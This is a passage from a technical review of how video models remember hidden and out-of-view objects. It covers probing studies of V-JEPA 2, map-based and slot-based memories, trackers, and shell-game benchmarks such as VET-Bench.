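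Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, tried to give V-JEPA 2's predictor better access to the past. They kept the model frozen and added a small memory of tokens from earlier frames, along with extra tokens that retrieve information from this memory and pass it to the predictor through attention. Overall accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose only from 52.57% to 54.35%, but some groups of videos improved much more. On fixed-camera tests of whether objects keep their properties, accuracy rose from 46.15% to 63.46%. These groups are small, and the evaluation picks the best context length for each one, so the larger gains may be partly luck. Yuan and colleagues also distinguish their stored patches from a persistent representation of an object, since the adapter retrieves evidence about earlier appearance but doesn't establish which patches belong to the same object.

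### Physics in the encoder's layers

Joseph and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and rose sharply to about 85–95% around a third of the way through the network, a region they call the Physics Emergence Zone. It was highest in the middle layers and declined toward the output. The pattern was similar for objects that vanished, changed shape or took impossible paths.

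The direction of an object's motion also became easy to decode at this depth, while its speed could be decoded in earlier layers. Joseph and colleagues found no evidence that the encoder detects impossible events by first computing each object's motion and then checking whether the motion makes sense, much as a physics simulator would. The probes for direction and for whether an event is possible relied on nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, which overlapped no more than random sets of the same size would.

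The two abilities seem to depend on some of the same attention heads. When Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between tokens close together in time, only in this zone's layers, accuracy on possible and impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 51.9%. The probe's R² for direction, where 1 is a perfect prediction, fell from 0.97 to 0.83. Accuracy at classifying still photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. Short-range attention over time therefore matters for detecting impossible events, but the experiment doesn't show that these heads keep track of an individual object.

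The information declines in later layers, and Joseph and colleagues found that new predictors did best on IntPhys when trained on middle layers. The encoder may therefore discard information the predictor needs. But this can't fully explain the failure with closed boxes, where the contents were still easy to decode from the encoder's tokens.

The results also depend heavily on the probe and the benchmark. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* used IntPhys 2 scenes, each with two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. For V-JEPA 2, a linear probe got 38.6% of scenes right, and a probe that could combine tokens from different moments got 66.0%. For VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, the figures were 31.4% and 73.9%.

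These probes learn from labelled examples and receive a representation of the entire clip. They can detect that a ball is missing by comparing visible frames from before the screen hides it and after the screen moves away, even if the encoder does not represent the ball while it is hidden.

### Does a weak trace count as persistence?

Xie and Alanwar's "absent" decisions don't mean that the predictor's output contains nothing about the ball. One ball at a low brightness may be closer to an empty background than to a normal ball, but it is still different from the background. To measure what remains, they draw a line from the absent world to the present one and calculate how far along it the prediction lies:

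α = ⟨ẑ − z_absent, z_present − z_absent⟩ / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, taken after averaging the tokens over the region. α is 0 when the prediction is identical to the absent world and 1 when it is identical to the present world. Errors at right angles to the line between these two worlds don't affect α.

For a moving ball at 0.53 seconds, α was 0.43. In the never-shown control it was 0.14, so that much can be attributed to bias. For a copy of the encoder's last visible tokens, it was 0.87. The share of the copy's signal that survives is

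(0.43 − 0.14) / (0.87 − 0.14) = 0.29 / 0.73 ≈ 40%.

At 2.93 seconds, α was still 0.33, halfway between the control (0.13) and the copy (0.53), which gives a share of 50%. The share is this high because the copy has become a worse match now that the ball should have moved away from its last visible position, not because the trace has grown stronger. The share is easier to interpret inside a moving box, where it fell from 41% after 0.53 seconds to 14% after 2.93 seconds.

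An α of 0.43 does not mean that the model is 43% confident. V-JEPA 2's training minimises absolute error. When two outcomes are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the more likely outcome, not an average weighted by probability. To find out how α relates to confidence, researchers would need to test a predictor for which they know the correct probabilities.

This trace can reasonably be called a form of memory. It lasts about three seconds and is specific to the ball's position. When the ball left the frame instead of being hidden, α was only 0.15 to 0.19, close to the control in which the ball was never shown. A suitably trained system might recover the ball from the trace.

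But object permanence requires more than retaining some information about an object. At the ball's expected position, the prediction is closer to an empty background, and a probe trained to recognise the ball in the encoder's tokens doesn't detect it there. A planner that compared this prediction with the two possible worlds, with and without the ball, would act as if the ball were gone. Xie and Alanwar did not test whether any later computation uses the retained information. These results suggest that V-JEPA 2 retains some information about a moving ball but, under these conditions, doesn't predict that the ball is still there. A stationary ball is a borderline case, since α stays between 0.44 and 0.57 and the decisions are divided.

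### Predicting pixels or the next token

Models that predict something other than an encoder's tokens might do better. Xie and Alanwar adapted their test for VideoMAE by comparing its reconstructed pixels with those of the two worlds. The controls failed at first because, with a ball of a single colour, the decision was "present" in 73% to 100% of cases even when the model had never seen a ball. VideoMAE's training normalises the pixels within each patch, which gave any evenly coloured surface an advantage in the comparison, and switching to a chequered ball fixed the problem.

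With this ball, 35% of the large VideoMAE model's decisions were "present" at the first step, 27% at the next and 3% after that. Most of these "present" decisions came from the largest ball, which the model reconstructed for about 0.3 seconds. The smaller models kept almost nothing.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts the next part of a video from the past, so it can't fill a hidden region from what is visible at that moment. Xie and Alanwar showed it a ball entering a box and then measured how likely it considered two outcomes when the box opened: a ball inside or an empty box. Their measure of memory is the evidence in favour of the ball minus the same evidence in a control. The unit is the nat, a unit of log-probability, and a positive value means that the ball's history made Cosmos more likely to predict it in the box:

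| Box | Time hidden | Compared with never-shown control | Compared with exit control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

Compared with the control that never shows a ball, Cosmos seems to remember the ball in all four cases. The control in which the ball leaves the frame changes this conclusion for the moving box. Cosmos is more likely to predict a ball after seeing one, even if that ball left the frame, and seeing the ball enter the moving box adds nothing to this effect. Xie and Alanwar can't explain why the last value is so far below zero.

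When the box is stationary, Cosmos seems to keep the ball where it went in. This fits the stored-trace account, which predicts that the model will place an object in a moving container where it was last visible. To confirm the account, the experimenters would also need to check whether Cosmos predicts the ball at the old position after the box has moved away. An index that attaches only to visible features would also fail with a moving container.

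### What training can add

Xie and Alanwar next trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for only 3,000 steps, with the encoder frozen, on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of "present" decisions for a ball in a moving box rose from at most 5% to 100% for every length of time the ball was hidden, up to 2.93 seconds. It stayed at 0% in both controls.

The training scenes came from the same renderer as the test, so a perfect score is not surprising. With backgrounds from natural video, the score was 85% to 97%. In the test with a ball moving through a hidden strip, the trained predictor continued to predict the ball for 1.6 seconds in at least 65% of scenes, even when the final frames showed that the strip was empty.

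The same training raised accuracy on the public IntPhys videos from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the model improved because it had learned to keep track of hidden objects, Xie and Alanwar trained other predictors without the masks that hid the inside of a box. In one version the objects moved normally, and in another nothing moved. In a third, every object jumped to a random position in each frame, so none stayed in place or followed a continuous path.

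The table compares these predictors. One IntPhys score uses two context frames. The other uses a rule from Garrido and colleagues, which takes the lowest surprise over several context lengths at each starting point. The last column gives "present" decisions for a hidden moving ball after 1.07 seconds.

| Training scenes | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Moving ball kept |
|---|---|---|---|
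| None (released model) | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Objects move | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump randomly | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

None of the three new predictors kept a ball in a closed box in more than 30% of scenes, yet their IntPhys scores rose too. With two context frames, two of them scored slightly higher than the predictor trained on boxes. So the gain on IntPhys is not evidence that the model learned about containers.

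It is weak evidence of permanence more generally. Predictors trained on moving and on motionless scenes had almost the same two-frame score, but one kept the moving ball far more often than the other. Even training on objects that jumped around at random brought nearly half of the improvement, probably by making the predictor more familiar with simple rendered scenes. The scoring rule matters as well. With two frames, the predictor trained on motionless scenes beat the one trained on random jumps by 5.1 points, but with the lowest-surprise rule they were practically equal. (Xie and Alanwar's version of this rule doesn't reproduce the published V-JEPA scores, so these figures are only useful for comparing their own predictors.)

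The random-jump result also shows a weakness in the two-world test. The random-jump predictor kept a stationary ball in at least 88% of scenes, although its training objects never stayed in place. A model trained on this renderer may pass the test by copying what it saw or by adapting to the style of the scenes. Tests on a different renderer or real video would be needed to tell whether it had learned that objects persist.

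After training on clips of real hands, the model's results on the benchmark and the two-world test diverged even more clearly. At first, only the predictor was trained, on clips with a coin in the hand and clips with no coin. It then predicted a coin whenever one had been visible, even if somebody had removed it before the hand closed. Training the encoder as well, and including clips with the coin removed, fixed this. On eight new events, the model predicted a coin every time it was still in the hand and never when it had been removed or had never been there. Yet its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

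Other experiments distinguish existence from location. One predictor was trained on natural video with masks that hid a block of the frame from some moment until the end of the clip. It continued to represent a moving ball until 1.1 seconds and a stationary one for the whole test. But when Xie and Alanwar added a comparison world in which the ball had stopped where it was last visible, that world was the closest match in 77% of scenes at 0.8 seconds, and the world with a moving ball was the closest in only 18%. The predictor mostly represented the ball as still existing, but in the wrong place.

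Continuing to train the smallest V-JEPA 2 model with masks that hid the same block in every frame had nearly the opposite effect. The resulting model kept moving balls for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but kept stationary ones in only 15% to 37% of scenes after 1.07 seconds. Latent prediction can therefore produce some memory for hidden objects, and what a model retains depends on its training. The new training differed from the original in several ways, so the experiments don't show which difference was responsible.

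### Whether a ball is there, and which ball it is

All of these tests measure whether a model represents that a ball is there, not which ball it is. If an identical-looking ball replaced the original inside the hidden strip in the two-world test, the pixels of the present world would not change, and neither would the model's score. A model could therefore pass by storing only a category code for "ball" attached to a position.

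IntPhys comes a little closer to testing whether a model tracks the same object, because some of its objects change shape while hidden. To detect the change, a model has to retain something about the object's appearance. But if the object keeps its shape, the test can't show whether the model treats it as the original or as an exact duplicate.

Xie and Alanwar's design could test memory for appearance if the two worlds contained balls of different colours. Testing memory for numerical identity would require at least two objects that look alike but have different histories, as in cups-and-ball tests. The existing results also come from scenes where the camera stays still while part of the frame is hidden, so they don't show what a model retains when the camera turns away from an object.

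## Memory for objects outside the camera's view

If neither the camera nor the ball moves, a ball behind a screen stays in the same part of the picture, so a model can keep track of it by remembering a position in the frame. This stops working when the camera moves. Suppose a robot sees a mug two metres straight ahead, turns 90° to the left and drives two metres forward. The mug hasn't moved, but it is now behind the robot, 135° to its right. To know this, the robot has to correct the mug's remembered position for each of its own movements:

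p_{t+1} = R⁻¹(p_t + v − d)

Here p is the mug's position relative to the camera, d is the camera's displacement, R is its rotation, and v is the mug's own displacement, which is zero if the mug stays put. A robot can roughly estimate d and R from its own commands, but a model processing video from a camera it doesn't control has to estimate them from the images. An error in the estimated rotation shifts the remembered positions of all objects at once. Errors also accumulate, so even a small error in an object's velocity makes its estimated position less accurate with each step it spends out of view.

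### Pointing to an object that has left the frame

In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested ten frozen models on video from a camera moving through real, static rooms. In each clip, an object is visible early on and out of view by the last frame. A probe receives the model's features for the clip, plus a summary of the object's appearance taken from frames that show it, and predicts the object's bearing, its direction relative to the camera at the end of the clip.

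The table shows the average error. The last column shows how well another probe could predict the camera's position and direction from the same features, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Type | Bearing error | Camera-pose score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 32.8° | 0.387 |
| VideoMAE | Video encoder | 36.5° | 0.203 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video encoder | 45.3° | 0.185 |
| MiniMax-H3 | Video generator | 56.0° | 0.048 |
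| Aether | World model | 61.2° | 0.019 |
| Wan | Video generator | 62.4° | 0.065 |
| DINOv2 | Image encoder | 65.4° | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VLM | 68.6° | 0.027 |
| LingBot-video | Video generator | 70.3° | 0.023 |
| CogVideoX | Video generator | 70.6° | 0.028 |

The result for Qwen2.5-VL concerns the visual tokens it passes to its language model, not what the language model could infer from them.

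Describing the visible scene well didn't help models much in locating unseen objects. DINOv2 beat VideoMAE on depth, on telling visible objects apart and on matching two views of a scene, yet its error in estimating the bearing of unseen objects was nearly twice as large. Across the ten models, bearing accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the camera-pose score and at most 0.43 with the other three measures. The link with camera pose makes sense, because pointing to an unseen object requires relating the present view to an earlier one. But a correlation over ten models is modest evidence, and Fast3R's lead may partly reflect its training data, which included some of the test scenes.

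A random guess, which would be off by 90° on average, is too easy a baseline, and every model in the table beats it. On clips of up to 16 frames, VideoMAE's error was about 30°, and removing all of the clip's visual tokens raised it by only about 6°, even though the probe then had only a summary of the object's appearance. An object that has just left the frame is probably not far outside it, so a probe can do fairly well by learning typical directions. The appearance summary may also help more than intended, because a video encoder's tokens for an object can contain information from the rest of the clip.

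Yin and colleagues ran several such controls on four models, using clips of 12 frames. The table shows how much the error changed when the probe lost part of its input:

| Removed from the input | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE | Wan | CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame except the last | +10.3° | +2.1° | +10.0° | −3.4° |
| The frames that show the object | +9.2° | +5.8° | +6.6° | +0.5° |
| All visual tokens | +9.7° | +6.1° | +13.6° | −0.8° |

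Only the changes for V-JEPA 2 and Wan are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the probes for these two models use earlier frames. VideoMAE, the most accurate of the four models, shows no clear benefit from them. Shuffling the features of the earlier frames changed the error by less than one degree in every model, so the probes seem to look up past content without following the camera's movements in order. However, each frame's features may already contain some information about the order.

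The study also encodes each clip afresh, with the frames that show the object still in the input, so it doesn't test whether a model updates its own memory as the camera moves. All eight models compared at different clip lengths did worse with 24 frames than with 8, and VideoMAE's error rose from 29.6° to 54.8°. (A longer clip also ends at a different place, so forgetting is not the only possible cause.)

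In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues tested the update more directly. They trained a small network to update the features of V-JEPA 2 or Wan after one camera movement, then applied it twice. The predicted features were closer than the starting features to the real features at the end point. Turning left and then driving forward leads to a different place than driving forward and then turning left, but the predictions were no more accurate with the two movements in the right order than with the order reversed. A similar network that used positions instead of visual features also failed to learn the order, so the problem may be the training method rather than the models' features.

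### Does the world go on while the camera looks away?

Video generators face a harder version of the problem, because something may happen while the camera points elsewhere. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with WRBench, a benchmark covering 9,600 videos from 23 generators. In one test, a cat on the bedroom floor jumps onto the bed as the camera turns away, so it should be on the bed when the camera turns back.

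Most of these videos could not be used to test memory, because the target left the view and came back clearly enough to judge in only 2,073 of them. Kling v2.6, which receives the camera movement as a text instruction, usually kept the target on screen, and 3.3% of its videos showed a usable return. The figure was 73% for Gen3C, which builds a 3D record of the scene from a source video.

Lu and colleagues conclude that current video generators tend to show a returning object as it was when it left the view, as if the event had paused. Changes that leave the object in place, such as folding or tipping over, were harder for them than changes of position. After the object returned, Gen3C scored 0.711 for events in which it had moved and 0.559 for events in which it had changed in place. A model can use a stored record of old surfaces to put an object back, but that record contains nothing about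 later changes. Greater size didn't help in one model family, where the model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.66 and the one with 14 billion scored 0.62.

These scores are only indirect evidence of forgetting. A VLM answers yes-or-no questions about each video, and the score is the average probability it gives to the correct answers, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62% of the endings were right. For 14 of the 23 models, the score for the target's state was higher after the return than while the target was visible (0.640 against 0.558 for Gen3C). The two scores cover different sets of videos, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many generators struggle to depict the event at all. Like the tests with hidden balls, the benchmark also can't distinguish the original cat from an identical replacement.

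Some failures may come from the software that runs a model rather than from the model itself. *Persistent Computational State* (Lin, 2026) cites a second benchmark, MBench, in which 14 models also failed to restore scenes correctly, and argues that this software is partly responsible. The software usually discards a model's internal state after each request, on the assumption that it can compute the state again. According to Lin, part of a world model's state can't be recomputed, so the software should save it. Discarding that state could explain why a scene changes between two requests, but not why a cat returns to the wrong place within a single continuous clip.

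### A map that shifts its contents

A model's memory can be built to update the positions of objects outside the view. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (Lillemark, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FloWM, a world model that stores the scene as a map seen from above, with the robot at its centre. In its main test, coloured blocks slide around a square room and bounce off the walls. The map has 33 × 33 cells, each with 256 learned features, and the memory holds five copies of it. One copy is for objects that stand still, and each of the other four is for objects that move one cell per step in a different direction.

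At each step, the memory changes according to

h_{t+1}(ν) = T_a⁻¹ ψ(ν) · U[h_t(ν); o_t],

where h(ν) is the copy for velocity ν and o_t is the encoded camera frame. U writes the frame into the cells that the camera can see. ψ(ν) then shifts the copy by its own velocity, and T_a⁻¹ shifts or rotates it against the robot's action a. These two shifts do the work of v, d and R in the first formula, and they apply to the whole map, including the part behind the robot. A small learned layer also mixes neighbouring cells and the five copies, so that the features of a block can pass from one copy to another when it bounces.

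Tests of a simpler version of FloWM on digits drifting across a flat canvas show how much each shift contributes. The squared error over 20 predicted frames was 0.0005 for the full model, 0.0041 without the velocity copies, and 0.1234 without the shift that offsets the observer's own motion. Giving the network the observer's movements as an extra input, instead of using them to shift the map, only reduced the error from 0.1234 to 0.1125.

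In the block room, FloWM's error was about one-twentieth that of a video generator with a sliding window of past frames. Lillemark and colleagues could read the blocks' positions from FloWM's memory with 96% accuracy, and from the generator's with less than 1%. They also used the models to plan a route to a red block in eight trials. FloWM ended 0.25 units from the ideal distance on average, compared with 4.1 for the generator, which often generated a red block that wasn't there.

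### Why two probes disagree about the map

The 96% figure depends on a powerful probe. McMillen and Yilmaz ran FloWM for 70 steps with camera frames and then for 70 more with only the robot's actions. At each step without frames, a probe predicted the exact cell of each of six differently coloured blocks. They compared a convolutional network that reads the whole map with a linear probe that scores each cell from that cell's features alone.

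The convolutional probe found 89% of the blocks outside the camera's field of view, and the single-cell probe found 66%. For blocks within it, the two were almost equally accurate, at 96.5% and 95.7%. The single-cell probe can succeed only if the block's features are in the correct cell and a linear readout can use them. For about a quarter of the unseen blocks it found, the convolutional probe must therefore have combined evidence from neighbouring cells or processed the features nonlinearly. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered, because the two probes differ in both respects.

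The gap between blocks in view and out of view appears even though the model received no frames in either case. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute it to a step in which FloWM generates a predicted frame and writes it back into its memory. When a block came into view during this phase, the larger probe's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.2%, although the model had received no new information about the block, so rewriting the features evidently makes them easier for the probe to read.

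### A record for each object

McMillen and Yilmaz compared FloWM with a memory that stores one node per object. Each node holds the object's position and velocity, their uncertainties, and the object's average colour. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, updates the position and velocity in two steps. It first moves the position forward by the velocity. If the camera then detects the object, the filter shifts the estimate toward the detected position, by an amount that depends on how uncertain each is. When the object is out of view, the filter performs only the first step.

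This tracker found 91% of the unseen blocks and used 14 kilobytes of memory, compared with FloWM's 5.6 megabytes. But FloWM works from pixels, while the simulator gave the tracker each block's outline, its position with about one pixel of noise, and the walls' locations. When scoring the tracker, the researchers also used the true identity of each detection to decide which node belonged to which block. The result shows that a node memory can work if perception is solved separately, but it doesn't show that the tracker is better than FloWM.

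The more interesting difference appeared when blocks moved in ways that FloWM's five copies don't cover. The table shows the percentage of unseen blocks that each memory found:

| Motion of the block | FloWM as released | FloWM after further training | Tracker, speeds 0 and 1 | Tracker, speeds 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell per step along one axis | 72.7 | 39.1 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| One cell per step along both axes (diagonal) | 3.5 | 11.0 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
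| Two cells per step along at least one axis | 4.2 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 93.9 |

FloWM has no copy of its map that moves diagonally, so it lost almost all of the diagonal blocks. The mixing layer could in principle supply the missing movement, but further training on videos with diagonal blocks helped little. A version of FloWM retrained from scratch on the original videos didn't quite match the released model, so a better training run might help more. FloWM would need 25 copies of its map to cover all the velocities in this test with built-in shifts.

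The tracker also assumed that objects moved at one of a few allowed speeds along each axis. It rounded its estimates to these values because even a small error in velocity leads to a large error in position after a long gap. With noisy positions and no rounding, it found only 47% of unseen blocks in the original setting. Rounding to the wrong values was worse than not rounding. The tracker that allowed only speeds of 0 and 1 found 5% of the fast blocks, compared with about 60% without rounding. The advantage of the node memory is that adding a speed requires changing a setting but doesn't enlarge the memory.

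FloWM did better than the tracker after very long gaps. Between 100 and 139 steps after the last sighting, it found 82% of the blocks and the tracker found 72%. This is partly because a single sighting gives the tracker a block's position but not its velocity. The tracker found almost none of the blocks it had seen only once, while FloWM found 30% of them. FloWM seems to infer a block's direction from one frame, though the cue it uses is unknown.

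### Slots

Slot models, which give each object its own vector, learn to divide a scene into objects without labels. Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts with a fixed number of these vectors, called slots, and has them compete for the patches of an image. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, describe the calculation. The share of patch n that goes to slot k is

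a_k[n] = exp(q_k · k_n / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_j · k_n / √d),

where q_k is the slot's query, k_n is the patch's key, d is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over all the slots. The shares of each patch add up to one, so a slot can gain a patch only at the expense of the others. Each slot then updates itself with an average of the patches' values, weighted by its shares. A few rounds of this usually leave each slot with one object or one part of the background.

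SAVi, a later model by Thomas Kipf and colleagues, extends the method to video by using the slots from one frame to form the queries for the next. The slot that held the mug is then likely to match the mug's patches again, but slots sometimes swap objects. Tran and colleagues identify two causes. First, a single vector has to represent both the object's changing appearance and its fixed identity. Second, when an object disappears behind something, its slot gets only a tiny share of every patch, but the averaging step divides by the slot's total share. This produces a full-strength update, and the slot starts to absorb other objects.

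Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, show that two models can be about equally good at finding objects but differ widely at keeping track of them. They measured agreement with the true outlines using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), on which 100 is perfect and chance is about 0. On single frames, a model that started afresh in every frame scored 41.7, and SlotContrast, a video model from 2025, scored 41.9. Over whole videos, where a slot has to stay with its object, the first model scored 12.1 and SlotContrast 32.1.

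Many video models include a learned predictor that estimates each slot's next state. When Li, Zhao and colleagues removed SlotContrast's predictor and copied the old slots forward, the video score was 33.0, no worse than before. They also built a model that finds objects independently in each frame and pairs old and new slots by feature similarity. It beat SlotContrast by 15.7 points on one set of rendered videos and scored slightly lower on real ones. They acknowledge that this matching can't recover an object's identity after it has disappeared and come back. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) also omits the predictor and uses a model trained only on images.

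SlotContrast trains each slot to resemble itself in the next frame and to differ from all other slots. In *Occam's Razor*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) object that this assumes a stable pairing between neighbouring frames, which breaks down when objects vanish and reappear. They try to separate what stays the same from what changes by reserving three quarters of each slot for lasting properties and one quarter for position, pose and motion. During training, the model reconstructs either the current frame or the previous one from the lasting part of the current slots and the changing part of the slots from the frame being reconstructed.

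Tran and colleagues give each slot two vectors, a local state for its present appearance and an identity state that changes more slowly. They also make smaller updates to slots that match nothing well. On real videos from YouTube, these changes raised the video-level ARI to 55.0, from 46.0 for the best earlier result in their comparison. On HOTA, a tracking score out of 100 that combines finding objects with keeping their identities, the model scored 9.4 points higher than a strong earlier model but reached only about 31, so it still tracks real objects poorly.

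The evidence is weaker for objects that disappear. In 53 rendered videos in which an object became fully hidden and then reappeared, the new model had an ARI of 71.3, compared with 69.1 for the best earlier model tested and 47.4 for SlotContrast. The 2.2-point lead is small, and ARI isn't very sensitive to losing track of an object because it counts every pixel, including the background. In one demonstration by Tran and colleagues, a prediction that put the whole scene into a single slot still scored 86.

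### Places and indices

FloWM's map fits the stored-trace account, but its trace also moves. The map stores features by location, and an object's identity over time is the continuous path its features take across the map. These features are enough to find "the red block", because they include colour. The map has no label for "the block that started on the left", so if two blocks were identical, finding that one would require tracing the map's contents back to their starting points. The velocity copies might keep two identical blocks separate as they cross, but every test so far has used blocks of different colours.

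In a node memory, the third node remains the third node whatever its position or colour, which makes it an explicit index. A slot has the same role, but training can leave it attached to the wrong object. Learned slots also carry more content than Pylyshyn's pointers. Tran and colleagues train the identity state to help reconstruct the object's appearance. When they dropped this requirement, the slots became more stable (video-level ARI rose from 68.6 to 74.4) but much worse at picking out objects (the score for foreground objects alone fell from 67.6 to 43.9). A classifier could also read an object's category from the identity state almost as well as from the local state, so the identity state resembles an object file more than a bare index.

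The designers built separate records into these systems, so the systems' success doesn't show that an ordinary video encoder or VLM develops anything similar. A system with an index also still needs traces, because it has to match an object that comes back into view to the right record. The tracker does this by comparing positions and colours, giving more weight to colour the longer the object has been out of sight. In a version of the block room where most videos had several blocks of the same colour, McMillen and Yilmaz found that 16% of the tracker's matches joined a detection to a record created for a different block, even though the tracker had the exact positions of the walls.

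## Telling identical objects apart as they move

In the block room, the tracker made some wrong matches when several blocks had the same colour. In a shell game, colour doesn't help at all. One of three identical cups hides a ball, and the cups trade places several times. As with Pylyshyn and Storm's crosses, the only way to tell which cup has the ball is to follow its path.

A model that receives separate frames can recover each object's path only if the frames are close enough together. Liu and Lee state the condition as 2d < Δ, where d is the farthest any object moves between frames and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects. Suppose identical cups always stay at least 20 cm apart. If no cup moves more than 9 cm between frames, the cup nearest to a given cup's old position must be that same cup. If the cups can move 11 cm, the nearest one may be a different cup.

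### Three cups and three swaps

Number the places 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. A swap is a permutation, a rule that assigns each place a new place. The swap (1 2) exchanges the cups in places 1 and 2 and leaves the third where it is. The table follows each cup through three swaps:

| | Cup that started at 1 | Cup that started at 2 | Cup that started at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
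| After (1 2) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After (2 3) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After (1 3) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Written as a composition, with the first swap on the right, this is

(1 3) ∘ (2 3) ∘ (1 2) = (2 3).

Suppose a ball is under the left cup in a row of three identical cups. The left and middle cups swap places, then the middle and right, then the left and right. The ball ends up back on the left, and the other two cups have changed places. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, the ball ends up in the middle. It also ends up there if the second swap never happens, so a model that misses only that swap gives the wrong answer.

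### VET-Bench

Liu and Lee built a benchmark, VET-Bench, around this test in March 2026. It has 50 videos of a shell game and 50 of a card game, in which the queen of hearts turns face down before the shuffle. Each video shows three objects and five swaps in about 12 seconds. Once the shuffle begins, no single frame shows which object is the target or which objects are swapping. Each swap takes two seconds, so a model sampling one frame per second gets two frames per swap, which Liu and Lee say is the minimum needed to follow it.

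Every existing model tested, including Gemini-3-Pro, scored close to the chance level of 33%. Most models were nearly perfect when the cups never moved, but the opening frames of those videos show the answer. A single swap lowered accuracy substantially, and after a few swaps it fell to about chance. Using only two cups didn't help, although the task then only requires knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

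The models' written answers suggest where they went wrong. Some described the shuffle only in general terms, or reported that the cups had returned to their original positions. Gemini-3-Pro often listed five swaps and updated the ball's position correctly after each one, but the swaps it listed were not the ones in the video. When the cups never moved, the Gemini-3 models often described swaps that had not happened if asked where the ball ended up. They were nearly always right when asked where it started.

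Older benchmarks had made models look better than this. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on cup games from the Perception Test, a collection of filmed scenes whose 3,525 test videos include 189 such games. In some of them, the cups are transparent or look different from one another, and a few clips run until somebody lifts the cups. When Liu and Lee removed the clips with such cues, 107 questions remained and the model's accuracy fell to 36%. On the 65 videos with three cups and at least one swap, it was 31%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is far smaller than the drop. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56% on another benchmark, VideoReasonBench, where arrows drawn on the frames mark each swap, but close to chance on VET-Bench.

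Sparse sampling does not seem to fully explain these failures, even though two frames per swap leave no margin for error. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL eight frames per second, it still did no better than guessing. With 16 frames per second and larger images, it scored 24% to 30%.

### The models that pass

By October 2026, the picture had changed for some closed models. Yang and colleagues tested open models from eight families, the largest with 397 billion parameters, and all of them scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench. Variants that reason at length before answering did no better. Two models from OpenAI were far above chance:

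| Accuracy (%) | Shell game | Card game | Real cup games (107) | Real, three cups and a swap (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.0 | 28.0 | 33.6 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22.0 | 38.0 | 38.3 | 27.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 34.0 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-6.1 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 90.8 |

Memorisation is unlikely to explain GPT-6.1's accuracy, although the test videos were public before OpenAI trained it. Yang and colleagues rendered 56 new card games, and the model got all of them right. They also mirrored the videos of real cup games from left to right. GPT-6.1 answered 91.3% of the mirrored videos correctly, compared with 92.2% of the originals. Mirroring changed the correct answer in 56 videos, and the model gave the old answer in only four of them.

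These models reason in text before they answer. GPT-5.5 used 2,740 reasoning tokens on average for a real cup game, and GPT-6.1 used 125. A comparison from November 2026 suggests that the reasoning is essential, at least in a related model. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, tested GPT-6 Sol with and without it. They also used games longer than those in VET-Bench, one set with 16 swaps on video and another with 50 swaps shown as still images:

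| Accuracy (%) | Shell game, 5 swaps | Card game, 5 swaps | Shell game, 16 swaps | Still images, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 26 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | 84 | 92 | 78 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 96 | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned, direct answer | 100 | 100 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM, direct answer | 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |

Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy drops too sharply for an accumulation of small errors to explain, so something else must go wrong in the longer videos. If the model misjudged each swap independently, at the rate its score on five swaps implies, it would still get about 88% of the 16-swap games right.

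The last two rows are models that Ye and colleagues trained for these games. General training on video seems to help less. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a training method that needs no labelled answers. On real videos, it raised a model's accuracy by 4.1 points on questions that require keeping a cumulative state, such as a running count, which can be kept without knowing which object is which. On the VET-Bench shell game, it raised accuracy only from 31% to 33%.

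### Seeing the swaps and combining them

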